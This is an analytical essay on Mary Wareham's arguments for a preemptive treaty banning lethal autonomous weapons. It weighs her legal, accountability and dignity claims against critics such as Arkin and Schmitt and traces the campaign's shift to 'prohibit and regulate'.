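# Mary Wareham's arguments for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons

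## Mary Wareham and the weapons she wants banned

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, from its founding in 2012 until March 2021. She argues that states should preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons by agreeing a treaty before armies field them. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva discuss them as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but have never agreed on a definition.

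Much of the argument concerns existing law. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. States wrote both rules with human soldiers in mind.

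The diplomacy has mostly taken place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states add protocols that prohibit or restrict particular weapons. It has five protocols so far, and states have discussed LAWS there since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up all the others. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, November 2026) counts 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

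### Career and authorship

Wareham worked on banning landmines before she turned to autonomous weapons. She finished a master's degree in political science in Wellington in 1995, worked for a year as a researcher for New Zealand's parliament, and then moved to Washington, where she helped Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Within two years, 122 countries had banned landmines, according to *The human stopping killer robots*, a 2021 profile by her old university, Te Herenga Waka. The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to the campaign and to Williams. Wareham shared in it only as someone who worked for the campaign, though some introductions call her a joint recipient.

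Wareham joined Human Rights Watch in 1998 and set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether governments comply with the mine treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's biography, *Mary Wareham*, she was advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand from 2006 to 2008 and worked on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In October 2012, Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and they agreed to found a campaign against killer robots, according to *Passing the Baton*, Wareham's farewell as its coordinator. She handed over that job in 2021 but stayed at Human Rights Watch, later as deputy director of its crisis, conflict and arms division. She spoke for the organisation at the UN in May 2025, and by January 2026 it listed her as a former deputy director.

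Readers often credit Wareham with texts that her colleagues wrote. *Heed the Call* (2018), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, makes the moral case for a ban. Its lead author was Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, as she says in an article that Human Rights Watch published in August 2018. "The Case for Banning Killer Robots" (2015) is by Stephen Goose, who directed the organisation's arms division. It ran in *Communications of the ACM* as one half of a debate with the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Vardi, the magazine's editor, introduced the debate in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

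Wareham's own work consists of speeches, interviews, short commentaries and one long survey, *Stopping killer robots* (Wareham, 2020), which reviewed the policies of 97 countries. She gave the speeches on behalf of the campaign or of Human Rights Watch, so they state an institution's position as much as hers. The interviews are looser and probably a better guide to how she thinks.

### The definition, and why she leaves it until last

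Wareham (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons in her *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, given in Moscow in September 2016. She described them as future systems that use sensors and artificial intelligence and can operate without meaningful human control once someone has started them. They would choose and engage targets on their own, without a person having to make the targeting and kill decisions for each attack.

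She also used the common image of a decision loop. A person "in" the loop has to approve an attack. A person "on" the loop supervises a system that can attack unaided, and can step in to stop it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the person is out of the loop. Her two tests give different results for a supervised weapon that picks its own targets. It would fall outside the definition because someone is on the loop, but it would seem to fall within it because nobody makes the decision in each individual attack.

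Wareham offered this as a general concept and declined to give a legal definition. She said states settle definitions at the very end of negotiations because the definition determines which weapons a treaty covers and therefore how strong it is. They have to decide whether to ban or restrict weapons before they can draft a definition that serves that purpose. Although she did not mention it, leaving the definition until last is also a tactical advantage because a government that dislikes the idea cannot use up the talks on the meaning of "autonomous". The drawback is that governments can support a ban while privately assuming it will not cover their own weapons.

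Moshe Vardi, the editor who introduced the Goose and Arkin debate, doubted that any such definition would work. He pointed to the film *The Terminator*, in which a separate defence network selects the victim, so the killer cyborg is, strictly speaking, just a fire-and-forget weapon. More seriously, he argued that a lethal act in modern war results from many decisions, some by people and some by machines, and he thought it nearly impossible to say which of them caused the death.

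Wareham has a partial answer. She told the Australian organisation SafeGround in 2020 that the common factor among the various weapons is the presence or absence of human control. This shifts attention from the nature of the machine to the conduct of the people around it, which investigators can at least examine. But the vagueness Vardi complained of remains, because it is unclear what counts as "meaningful" human control.

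### Meaningful human control

The campaign chose the words "meaningful" and "control" with care. In SafeGround's interview *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), Wareham explained that "judgment" and "intervention", which some governments prefer, imply a weaker role for the human than "control" does. "Meaningful" specifies that the control must be substantive, so pressing a button whenever a screen prompts it would not be enough.

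She then divided the concept into three parts, using a scheme that Harvard's clinic drafted and the campaign adopted in 2019.

- The decision-making part concerns the operator, who needs enough information to judge whether an attack complies with law and ethics. That means understanding the surroundings, how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and having time to deliberate.
- The technological part concerns features of the weapon itself. It should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information to the operator, and allow the operator to intervene after activation.
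- The operational part consists of limits on use: how long the system runs, over how large an area and of what kind, and against which targets, people or objects. Wareham added that it may matter whether the weapon moves or stays put.

On this scheme, a commander plausibly has meaningful control over a drone that searches for warships over empty sea for ten minutes, but loses it when the same drone searches for vehicles over a city for a day. Over the city, the operator's knowledge of what is below goes out of date within minutes, and the drone will encounter things that nobody foresaw.

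That result is sensible, and it shows that, at least for many weapons, control depends on the particular use as well as the weapon. Docherty writes in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020) that none of the components is sufficient by itself, and neither she nor Wareham says how many minutes or square kilometres are too many. Wareham acknowledged that the acceptable level of control "requires a negotiation".

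In Moscow she had gone further, arguing that if states require meaningful human control over lethal force in each individual attack, they "in effect prohibit" fully autonomous weapons. The campaign defines these weapons as lacking such control, so the requirement would leave them with no lawful use, and states could ban them without listing specific hardware. She pointed out that the law already makes control a duty in other areas, such as environmental treaties that oblige states to control pollution.

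This reasoning works, but only for use. A state could obey the rule and still develop, build and store the weapon in case it later decides to break the rule. Wareham also wants to ban development and production, so the treaty needs a separate prohibition that describes what nobody may build, which requires the definition she postponed.

### Iron Dome, the Harpy and the Korean sentry

In the Moscow speech, Wareham classed armed sentry robots, automated defence systems and loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find something to strike) as precursors. These existing weapons have some autonomy but still have a person in or on the loop, and she said that nobody should regard them as fully autonomous. In September 2020 she similarly told SafeGround that the campaign's ban was about future systems, "not these existing ones".

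She drew the line differently in another interview that year, with the writers' group Collective 20. She said the campaign opposed the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry robot on South Korea's border with the North; the Harpy and Harop, two Israeli loitering munitions; an American anti-ship missile; a British experimental aircraft; and Chinese and American drone swarms. It was not "going after" existing systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, or Phalanx, a gun that protects American warships. Some of the weapons she opposed were still in development, but the sentry was not, and she said herself that Israel was already selling the Harpy and Harop to Azerbaijan and other countries.

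Wareham may have been speaking loosely, and meant that these systems showed where the technology was heading. Or perhaps the exempt systems differ in that they shoot at rockets and missiles, which would explain the sentry robot, which shoots at people, but not the anti-ship missile. A remark later in the same interview suggests a better explanation. Wareham said the burden of proof lies with the states developing the weapons, who must explain how human control works in a given system and make the case for exempting it, as states had to do in earlier treaties. On that reading, even an existing weapon is exempt only if its owner can show that someone controls it.

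The sentry robot makes that hard to show. According to The Conversation's 2015 article *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, it has an automatic mode in which it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away without human intervention. If that description is right, a soldier can change the robot's legal category from precursor to fully autonomous weapon by switching modes. Yet Wareham listed South Korea and Israel among the 15 states that said at the April 2016 CCW meeting that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

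A ban that covers the SGR-A1 or the Harpy would require governments to give up weapons they already own, as the mine treaty did, and not just plans for future ones. It would be "preemptive" only in the weaker sense of coming before such weapons are widespread. By 2020 Wareham's own list of targets was too broad for the word. The campaign's allies have since gone further. In *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), Common Dreams quoted a programme director at Amnesty International as saying that autonomous weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

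### From a ban to "prohibit and restrict"

The demand was simple at first but has changed over the years. In its first report on the subject, Human Rights Watch (2012) described future weapons and called for a ban before they arrived. Goose defended that position in 2015 against people who preferred restrictions. In the essay that Human Rights Watch also published, he argued that if a treaty allowed the weapons in certain places or for certain missions, armies would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle, and that the weapons would spread once they were legitimate. Wareham was still making a similar case in March 2019, when she told the CCW in her *Statement on Options for Future Work* that an absolute ban would be easier to enforce than a complex set of rules because it would be clearer and leave fewer cases to decide one by one.

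Eight months later the campaign circulated a proposal that was a complex set of rules, or at least the outline of one. Docherty (2020), in *FAQ Treaty Elements*, described it as a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor processing, current or future. Within that wide field it would impose three kinds of duty, which Docherty's chapter, in the version that Human Rights Watch published in June 2020, sets out in detail:

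- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
- prohibitions on systems that are unacceptable by nature, namely those that always operate without such control and possibly those that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent people;
- positive obligations to keep all the remaining systems under meaningful control whenever someone uses them.

Wareham's language followed, and her 2021 farewell message refers to a treaty "to ban or restrict" the weapons. By November 2024 the phrase was "prohibit and regulate", which Wareham (2024), in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion*, described as the campaign's longstanding call, then five years old. Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported that August that the UN Secretary-General wanted a similar treaty by 2026, which would prohibit systems that work without human control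 and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all others.

The newer structure keeps most of Wareham's earlier position. The weapons she wanted to ban in 2016 are still on the prohibited list, and the duty of human control was part of her case from early on. The newer structure also deals with the awkward systems better. Phalanx no longer needs an exemption, since it can fall under the rules for regulated weapons, and nobody has to decide whether the Korean sentry is "fully" autonomous before some rule applies to it.

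But in doing this, the campaign gave up the advantage that Wareham had claimed in March 2019. Officials must judge limits on duration, area and type of target case by case, often with information that only the army in question holds. Goose's worry about restrictions in the heat of battle applies fully to these limits, and neither Docherty in her chapter nor Wareham in her later statements really answers it.

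Wareham's *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (May 2025) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people and guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. It does not use the word "preemptive." The ban on targeting people keeps the simplicity of her earlier demand because it depends on what the weapon attacks, which is easier to establish than how much control somebody had over it. It has a close precedent in the antipersonnel mine, the weapon her career began with. A mine also attacks whoever sets off its sensor, and Wareham called it the "dumb end" of the same concern. In December 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a new call for this narrower prohibition.

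## Compliance with the laws of war and the accountability gap

Wareham gives two legal reasons for a treaty. She argues that fully autonomous weapons would probably break IHL, and that nobody would be held accountable when they did. Her colleagues at Human Rights Watch, with Harvard's clinic, set out the first argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and developed the second in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Docherty wrote. Wareham has repeated both ever since, sometimes more cautiously than the originals. In 2012 Human Rights Watch said flatly that the weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, while Wareham told her Moscow audience in 2016 only that they "would likely violate" the law.

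### Why the weapons might break the law

The compliance argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IHL requires attackers to respect distinction and proportionality.
2. In real wars both rules depend on judging what people intend and what their surroundings mean, often in situations that nobody foresaw.
3. Machines lack that judgment.
4. Fully autonomous weapons would therefore break the law.

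Docherty argues in *Mind the Gap* that soldiers recognise civilians partly from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which they can read because they are human too. She thinks proportionality is even harder for a machine to judge, because the legal test is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and a small change in the facts can change the answer.

Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to circle over a road and attack armed men. Twenty minutes later it finds one, but he sees it too, puts down his rifle and raises his arms. From that moment it is illegal to attack him, so the weapon has to detect the gesture, classify it as surrender and break off. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) recounts a similar case from the 1991 Gulf War, when a group of Iraqi soldiers waved bed sheets and undershirts at an American Pioneer drone, the first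 time anyone had surrendered to an unmanned system. The Pioneer was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, so the soldiers were signalling to the people using it. With a fully autonomous weapon, there would be no person to signal to, and its designers would have had to prepare it to recognise improvised signals such as waved undershirts.

Better training data might solve that problem, but it is less clear that it would solve proportionality. The same munition may lawfully attack a truck full of ammunition on an empty road. If the truck then parks beside a clinic, it is still a military target, but the harm to patients now has to be weighed against the truck's military value. That value depends on whether the ammunition is for tonight's assault or for a depot, which a camera cannot show. The commander could set a rule before launch, such as never striking near a building, but then a person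 has made the proportionality judgment, crudely and in advance. Such a rule also goes some way towards the limits on use that the campaign now asks for.

Ordinary missiles raise the same difficulty, since a fighter can surrender after the pilot has fired. Pilots routinely attack targets they cannot see, and nobody seriously calls their missiles unlawful for that reason. Autonomy adds time between the decision to launch and the strike. A pilot's knowledge of the target may be a minute old when the missile lands, whereas the operator of a loitering weapon may never have known about that particular target.

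### Biased data, hacking and deceptive inputs

A machine that usually reads such scenes correctly might still fail in ways that people do not. In *As Killer Robots Loom, Demands Grow to Keep Humans in Control* (2020), Human Rights Watch relayed warnings from AI experts and technology workers. They warned that because training data reflects social biases, weapons might attack people with certain profiles disproportionately often, that hackers might break into the weapons, and that an enemy might make small changes to their inputs that would "trick them in ways no human would ever be fooled". Wareham also raised hacking with SafeGround, citing a Pentagon directive whose glossary mentioned hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). She worried too that systems that sort people into categories would make it easier to kill a whole category.

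Hacking is the weakest of these points as an argument for human control. A remotely piloted drone can be hacked too, and it depends on a radio link that the enemy can also attack. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt has replied to the point about deception that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and no one has concluded from this that human-operated weapons are indiscriminate.

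Soldiers can also be fooled or prejudiced, but the same flaw in a weapon's software can affect more people. A trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy until someone fixes it, even though it may not fool a second soldier. A skewed dataset likewise endangers everyone who fits the profile, wherever the army sends the weapon, and not just the people one prejudiced soldier meets. This may be the most durable part of the compliance argument, because it holds even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average.

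### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who debated Goose in 2015, thinks machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, an opinion piece for the Boston Globe, compared them with ordinary soldiers and did not claim they would be perfect. He cited a US surgeon general's report on the Iraq war as evidence that soldiers do not respect civilian life enough. Soldiers kill civilians out of carelessness, anger and frustration. A robot has no anger, may have better sensors, can combine more information before firing, and could report violations by the soldiers beside it.

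For Arkin, a robot's main advantage is that it can take risks, because an army can replace it. If a car does not slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier who thinks it may carry a bomb has a few seconds to decide and a strong reason to shoot. A robot can wait to find out whether there is a bomb. In this case the robot protects civilians without reading anyone's intentions, so the premise that compliance depends on human judgment is too general.

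But this advantage belongs to unmanned weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. A remotely operated robot at the checkpoint is just as expendable, and its operator is just as safe. Arkin also needs to claim that the autonomous machine decides better than a calm operator at a screen, and his points about fear and self-defence do not support that claim. The machine's speed and ability to combine data do support it, but they matter in some kinds of combat and much less at a checkpoint. The commander also still has to choose the patient setting.

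Schmitt had more specific evidence of human error. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq made a close visual pass of two American Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Having a person in the loop clearly guarantees very little. But the computers on the *Vincennes* only got a measurement right, and judging whether an aircraft is hostile takes more than that. One could conclude that crews need better displays.

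Arkin and Wareham would both keep today's autonomous weapons off the battlefield. Arkin supports a moratorium until someone has shown that the weapons are safe and effective, and a ban if they turn out not to reduce harm to civilians. He and Wareham disagree about whether research should continue and whether it should be possible to lift the prohibition.

### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with the unlawful use of lowful ones. A rifle is still a lawful weapon even if a soldier murders civilians with it. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War were too inaccurate to use against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt reasoned that even an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise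 civilians could be lawful, for example if an army used it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy launched it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. He accepted that a weapon intended for use against people in cities would be unlawful unless it could tell civilians from fighters.

Schmitt also argued that if the weapons cannot comply with IHL, existing law already forbids them, and if some of them can, a total ban goes too far. The first point is a weak objection to a treaty, since states adopted one against biological weapons, which by Schmitt's own account customary law also forbids. The second point is stronger, and it defeats the compliance argument as a case against every fully autonomous weapon.

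Docherty answered in *Mind the Gap* by pointing to how armies had used cluster munitions. Before the 2008 treaty on those weapons, their defenders also said that armies could lawfully fire them at a target in an empty desert, but generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. Wareham made the same argument to SafeGround, saying that "you never have a clean battlefield". That is an exaggeration if it includes the high seas, but it describes most recent wars well enough. The cluster munition precedent is good evidence because it is a record of what happened. It supports a prohibition on weapons that an army could easily move from the desert to a town, but it is less relevant to torpedoes.

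Schmitt admitted that one rule is complicated to translate for a machine because it relies on human reasonableness. When attackers are in doubt about a person's status, they must treat that person as a civilian, and doubt counts if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman (2013) worried that a ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether automation could make force more precise and less harmful to civilians. They still thought the weapons needed special rules, and wanted states to develop codes of conduct gradually, based on the existing principles of war. In *Armed Robots*, an article for The New Republic, they called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows the benefits. Their warning about lost precision is a good argument against banning automation in general, but a weaker one against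 requiring human control, because an army could keep the better sensors and guidance and still have a person decide whether to attack.

### Wareham's answer

Wareham also argued her side of the dispute in *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans*, which the Boston Globe published in October 2020 and Human Rights Watch republished. She quoted Arkin's claim about ethical performance without naming him, and countered it with the view of another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, that computers may do some tasks better than people but killing is not one of them. She added that a machine without emotions would be more likely to carry out an unlawful order if someone had programmed it to. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. Arkin's list of the advantages of having no emotions leaves out this disadvantage.

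Wareham's main argument was that technical fixes alone are not an adequate or appropriate regulatory response. She pointed out that none of the nine UN meetings since 2014 had spent much time on whether better programming could solve the problem, and that diplomats showed little interest in the possible benefits of removing human control.

The diplomats' silence does not show whether a program can recognise surrender. That is a question for engineers, and diplomats could ignore even a good answer. Wareham had given SafeGround a better explanation for the silence a few weeks earlier. She said that it was hard to get anyone to say good things about these weapons, that governments denied developing them, and that manufacturers had taken material off the web since the campaign began. If the campaign made it embarrassing to praise the weapons in public, the absence of praise is weak evidence about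 their merits.

On a more charitable reading, Wareham meant only that technical standards had no political future as a form of regulation. The meetings are decent evidence for that. In 2019, states in the CCW agreed that "human responsibility" for the use of force "must be retained", according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. But Arkin's claim was about what machines will be able to do, not what governments will accept.

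She gave a better reply in the SafeGround interview, where she said that even if someone could program the laws of war into a machine, there would still be "stupid" autonomous weapons before the "super smart" ones. Her point applies even if Arkin's ethical robot is possible, because it concerns what armies will field in the meantime. Arkin would answer with his moratorium. A moratorium needs an agreed test of when a weapon is safe enough and someone other than the weapon's owner to run the test, and his article proposes neither.

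The dispute was still open in 2025, when the Harvard National Security Journal ran a symposium on the work of the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller. One critical commentary was *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller doubted that his critics would ever agree with him about the weapons' potential.

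Human Rights Watch has slightly changed its wording since 2015, when Docherty wrote that machines "must be programmed in advance" and so could not handle the unforeseen. In a later report, which Common Dreams covered after Donald Trump's return to the White House, the organisation said when discussing the policing of protests that the weapons could not be "pre-programmed or trained" for every situation. Adding "or trained" accounts for machine learning, in which a system generalises from examples and nobody writes a rule for each case. It also weakens the argument, because soldiers are not trained for every situation either.

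A comparison of error rates, with machines and people judging the same scenes under the same conditions, would settle the matter. Neither Arkin nor Wareham cited one in 2020. Without it, the claim that machines will always lack the necessary judgment looks too confident. Wareham told SafeGround that the technology was "unproven", which is easier to defend. That description puts the burden of proof on the armies that want to use the technology, but it also means that good enough results could one day remove the objection.

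### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Suppose now that the munition kills the man with his hands up. The accountability argument would apply even if such errors were rare:

1. International law obliges states to prosecute war crimes and gives victims a right to a remedy.
2. The weapon cannot be the defendant, because it forms no intentions and punishment means nothing to it.
3. The operator, commander, programmer and manufacturer would usually escape liability as well.
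4. Fully autonomous weapons would therefore leave some unlawful killings with nobody responsible, and states should ban them.

Most of *Mind the Gap* defends the third premise. Docherty begins with the operator, who meant to attack armed enemies. Because a crime normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, she argues that he would be directly responsible only if he had launched the weapon intending a crime. Even then, he and the programmer could each blame the other.

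Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty sees obstacles to applying each of these conditions to an autonomous weapon. A robot has no guilty mind, so strictly speaking there is no underlying crime. The commander may have had no warning of what the weapon would do. He cannot punish it, and it may act too fast for him to stop it. If communications fail, he may not have effective control over it.

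The programmer and the manufacturer are even further removed from the killing and would rarely have intended or foreseen it. The remaining option is civil law, where a victim can sue for damages without proving a crime. Docherty focuses on the United States, reasoning that if victims cannot win in a country so friendly to lawsuits, they are unlikely to win elsewhere. The US government does not allow suits over policy choices, combat or events abroad. Its contractors are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not conceal any known danger.

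Even a victim who got past immunity would have to prove a defect. A civilian's death would not prove a manufacturing defect, where a product fails to work as designed, because IHL tolerates some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as intended. Proving a design defect usually requires showing that a safer alternative was available, and there may be little to compare a new class of weapon with. Docherty also considers no-fault compensation, which the United States uses for vaccine injuries. It would pay victims without blaming anyone, but she regards blame as part of what they are owed.

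### How large the gap is

Much of the civil liability part of the accountability gap argument does not depend on autonomy, because immunity would block claims by victims of a fully autonomous weapon just as it blocks claims by victims of other weapons. Docherty's own example is the airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes*. People made the decision to fire, and American courts still dismissed the claims of the dead passengers' families and protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon.

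The state that used the weapon would also remain responsible under international law, and Docherty concedes that this would be relatively easy to establish. The accountability gap therefore concerns individuals. Docherty thinks individual accountability matters because punishment may deter future offenders and because identifying a culprit keeps a whole people from being blamed. State responsibility also gives victims little recourse of their own, since a foreign government can usually claim immunity in court.

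Criminal liability depends largely on whether the weapon is more like a soldier or a missile. Command responsibility seems unworkable partly because Docherty treats the weapon as a subordinate that cannot commit crimes. If it is more like a missile, there is no subordinate, and the person who launched it is the attacker. When an ordinary missile malfunctions and hits a house, lawyers tend to call it an accident, and nobody calls the absence of a culprit an accountability gap. Docherty replies that the comparison changes little, because the operator would still not have foreseen the deaths.

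That argument holds for a particular death but is less convincing for deaths in general. A commander who sends out a thousand munitions may know that a few will kill the wrong people, without knowing which. He does not intend those deaths, but they are hardly accidents. An offence of reckless deployment would fit here, since recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Docherty discusses recklessness mainly as a matter for civil suits. She also asks whether one robot's error would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software. It surely should, because shared software makes a repeated error more likely than it would be among soldiers, and so much of the accountability gap would close after the first known failure.

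Wareham's solution is to change the crime. She said in Moscow that if the law required meaningful human control, a commander could be criminally liable for using any weapon without it. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the commander launched a weapon nobody could properly control, not that he intended or foresaw a particular death. Drunk-driving laws work in much the same way, because a driver is guilty even if he hits no one. The word "meaningful" is the weak point, because Wareham says the limits on time and area are still a matter for negotiation. Until they are settled, a court cannot fairly imprison someone for breaking the rule.

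Her solution also weakens the last step of the argument, from the accountability gap to a ban. If states can make it a crime to use a weapon without human control, they can also make it a crime to deploy an unreliable one, and leave the weapon itself legal. In *Mind the Gap*, Docherty objects that proposed liability rules would bring compensation without blame. That objection applies to no-fault schemes but not to a new crime, which would carry as much blame as the one Wareham proposes. The need for accountability is therefore a reason for new law, but a ban is only one option. The advantage of a ban is that prosecutors would not have to dispute a weapon's error rate with the army that holds the data.

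Wareham told SafeGround that people harmed by drone strikes in countries such as Yemen and Somalia already get no justice, and that with fully autonomous weapons there would be "just no hope" of accountability. But those drones had pilots and commanders, so on her own account human control has not produced accountability. The victims lacked a government willing to investigate its own forces and a court willing to hear them, and the same governments would have to enforce her new offence. Human control does at least leave someone whom a later government or an international court could prosecute.

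## Human dignity, the Martens Clause and public conscience

Wareham's moral objection, unlike her two legal arguments, applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. In her 2016 Moscow speech, she argued that giving up human control over who lives and dies would deprive people of their inherent dignity, because a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or "the significance of its loss".

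In November 2020, Wareham (2020) returned to the point in *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch*, saying the campaign regarded certain systems as "unacceptable per se" because they would undermine human dignity. Her example was weapons that use sensors to identify people and apply force to them automatically. She treated weapons too complex for their users to understand as a separate case, so her dignity objection would still apply to a simple, predictable weapon that automatically attacked people.

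Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, separated the legal objection from the moral one with two questions, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018). He asked whether the weapons could "do or enable proper targeting", and whether machines should hold the power of life and death even if they could. The moral objection would remain even if engineers settled the first question.

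### Missiles, mines and algorithms

No weapon understands what a life is worth, so Wareham's claim has to be about who makes the decision to kill. A pilot who fires a missile at a man on a road has decided to cause his death and is capable of understanding it. If a loitering munition selects the man after circling for twenty minutes, nobody has decided anything about him in particular.

The same is true of an antipersonnel mine, since the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. Wareham can accept that comparison, but she said in Moscow that states had banned mines because they were indiscriminate and beyond control. The mine treaty is therefore a weak precedent for a ban based on dignity alone.

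Artillery is a harder case for her. A gun crew shelling a trench does not know who is in it and does not consider them individually. Human Rights Watch writes that a killing violates dignity if the killer does not take the worth of the individual victim into account. On a strict reading, much of the killing in any modern war would violate dignity, including much that is lawful and that the campaign has never proposed to ban.

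Heyns's version of the argument is stronger. He objected to machines that release force "without the ability to consider whether there is no other way out". The officer who orders the shelling can consider this at the time, with some idea of who is in the trench. Someone who laid a mine a year ago has no chance to do so, and the operator of a munition that searches all day has little chance. On this view, dignity requires that a person judged the attack necessary shortly before it happened, which makes dignity partly a matter of degree. If an operator can see six enemy soldiers and launches a weapon that automatically selects which to hit first, their deaths seem no more undignified than deaths by shellfire. Heyns's argument therefore supports the campaign's limits on time and area better than it supports a rule that no sensor may ever select a person.

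*Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) summarises the scholarly dispute. Frank Sauer argues that death by algorithm matters to the person dying because the machine "has no conception of what its action means". A soldier may also relent, but nobody can appeal to a program's humanity. Critics answer that victims may not care what kills them, that real soldiers often fall short of this standard, that dignity is a vague concept, and that fewer mistaken deaths would outweigh any indignity.

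The point about what victims care about is not very strong, because people can be wronged in ways they never notice. The point about mistaken deaths is much stronger. Suppose piloted drones kill twelve bystanders in a hundred strikes, and autonomous drones kill eight. Anyone who rejects the autonomous drones for the sake of dignity accepts four more deaths so that a human makes each decision, and the people living under the drones might well prefer the autonomous ones. The position is not absurd, since many people oppose torture even where it would save lives. But Wareham does not argue in either speech that dignity would justify the extra deaths, and *Heed the Call* does not discuss the trade-off. Both assume that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians, in which case there would be no trade-off.

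Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, argues that an army insults the people it targets by sending such a weapon, because doing so shows a belief that they do not deserve a live operator's consideration. This argument avoids any claim about what machines can comprehend, but it depends on the army's reasons. An army that chose the weapon because it killed fewer bystanders would be showing some regard for the people on the ground. Having a human operator may not prevent the insult either. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) reports that the campaign itself warned in 2024 that remote platforms can "dehumanize" people and reduce them "to data points".

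### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch uses the Martens Clause to connect its moral argument to a legal one, which governments can less easily ignore. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over military occupation. The great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying forces, while weaker states thought the proposed rules protected civilians too little. Under his compromise, people in situations the rules did not cover, such as resistance fighters, would still have the protection of international law, as derived from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Some historians are less charitable about Martens's motives, and Rotem Giladi described his diplomacy as "power politics veiled by humanitarian rhetoric".

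The 1949 Geneva Conventions used the clause only to say what would still bind a state that withdrew from them. Additional Protocol I of 1977 placed it among the general principles and gave it its modern wording, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Most weapons treaties since 1925, including the CCW, also mention it in their preambles, although a preamble creates no binding rule by itself.

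The Martens Clause applies where no specific treaty rule does. Human Rights Watch says that fully autonomous weapons meet this condition because international humanitarian law covers them only in general terms, through the rules of distinction and proportionality. That condition seems too easy to meet, since almost every new weapon has no treaty of its own at first. If Schmitt is right that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it, there may be no gap for the clause to fill.

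Lawyers also disagree about what the clause does when it applies. On the narrowest reading, it means only that customary law still binds states where no treaty does, so an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. On the widest, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took the middle position that humanity and conscience guide the interpretation of other rules when those rules are unclear.

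Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes two of the clause's three phrases redundant, because the clause already lists custom. This is a good argument against the narrow reading, but it does not establish the widest one, since Cassese's reading also gives every phrase a function.

Governments disagree about the Martens Clause. In 2015 the United States told the CCW that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted humanity and conscience as a "relevant and important paradigm" for discussing the ethics of automation. At the same meeting Russia called the clause "an integral part of customary international law". Yet in 2019 both governments rejected negotiations on a new treaty as "premature", so a government can evidently endorse the clause without accepting the campaign's conclusion. The African Group, by contrast,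 invoked the clause in 2018 and called for a preemptive ban.

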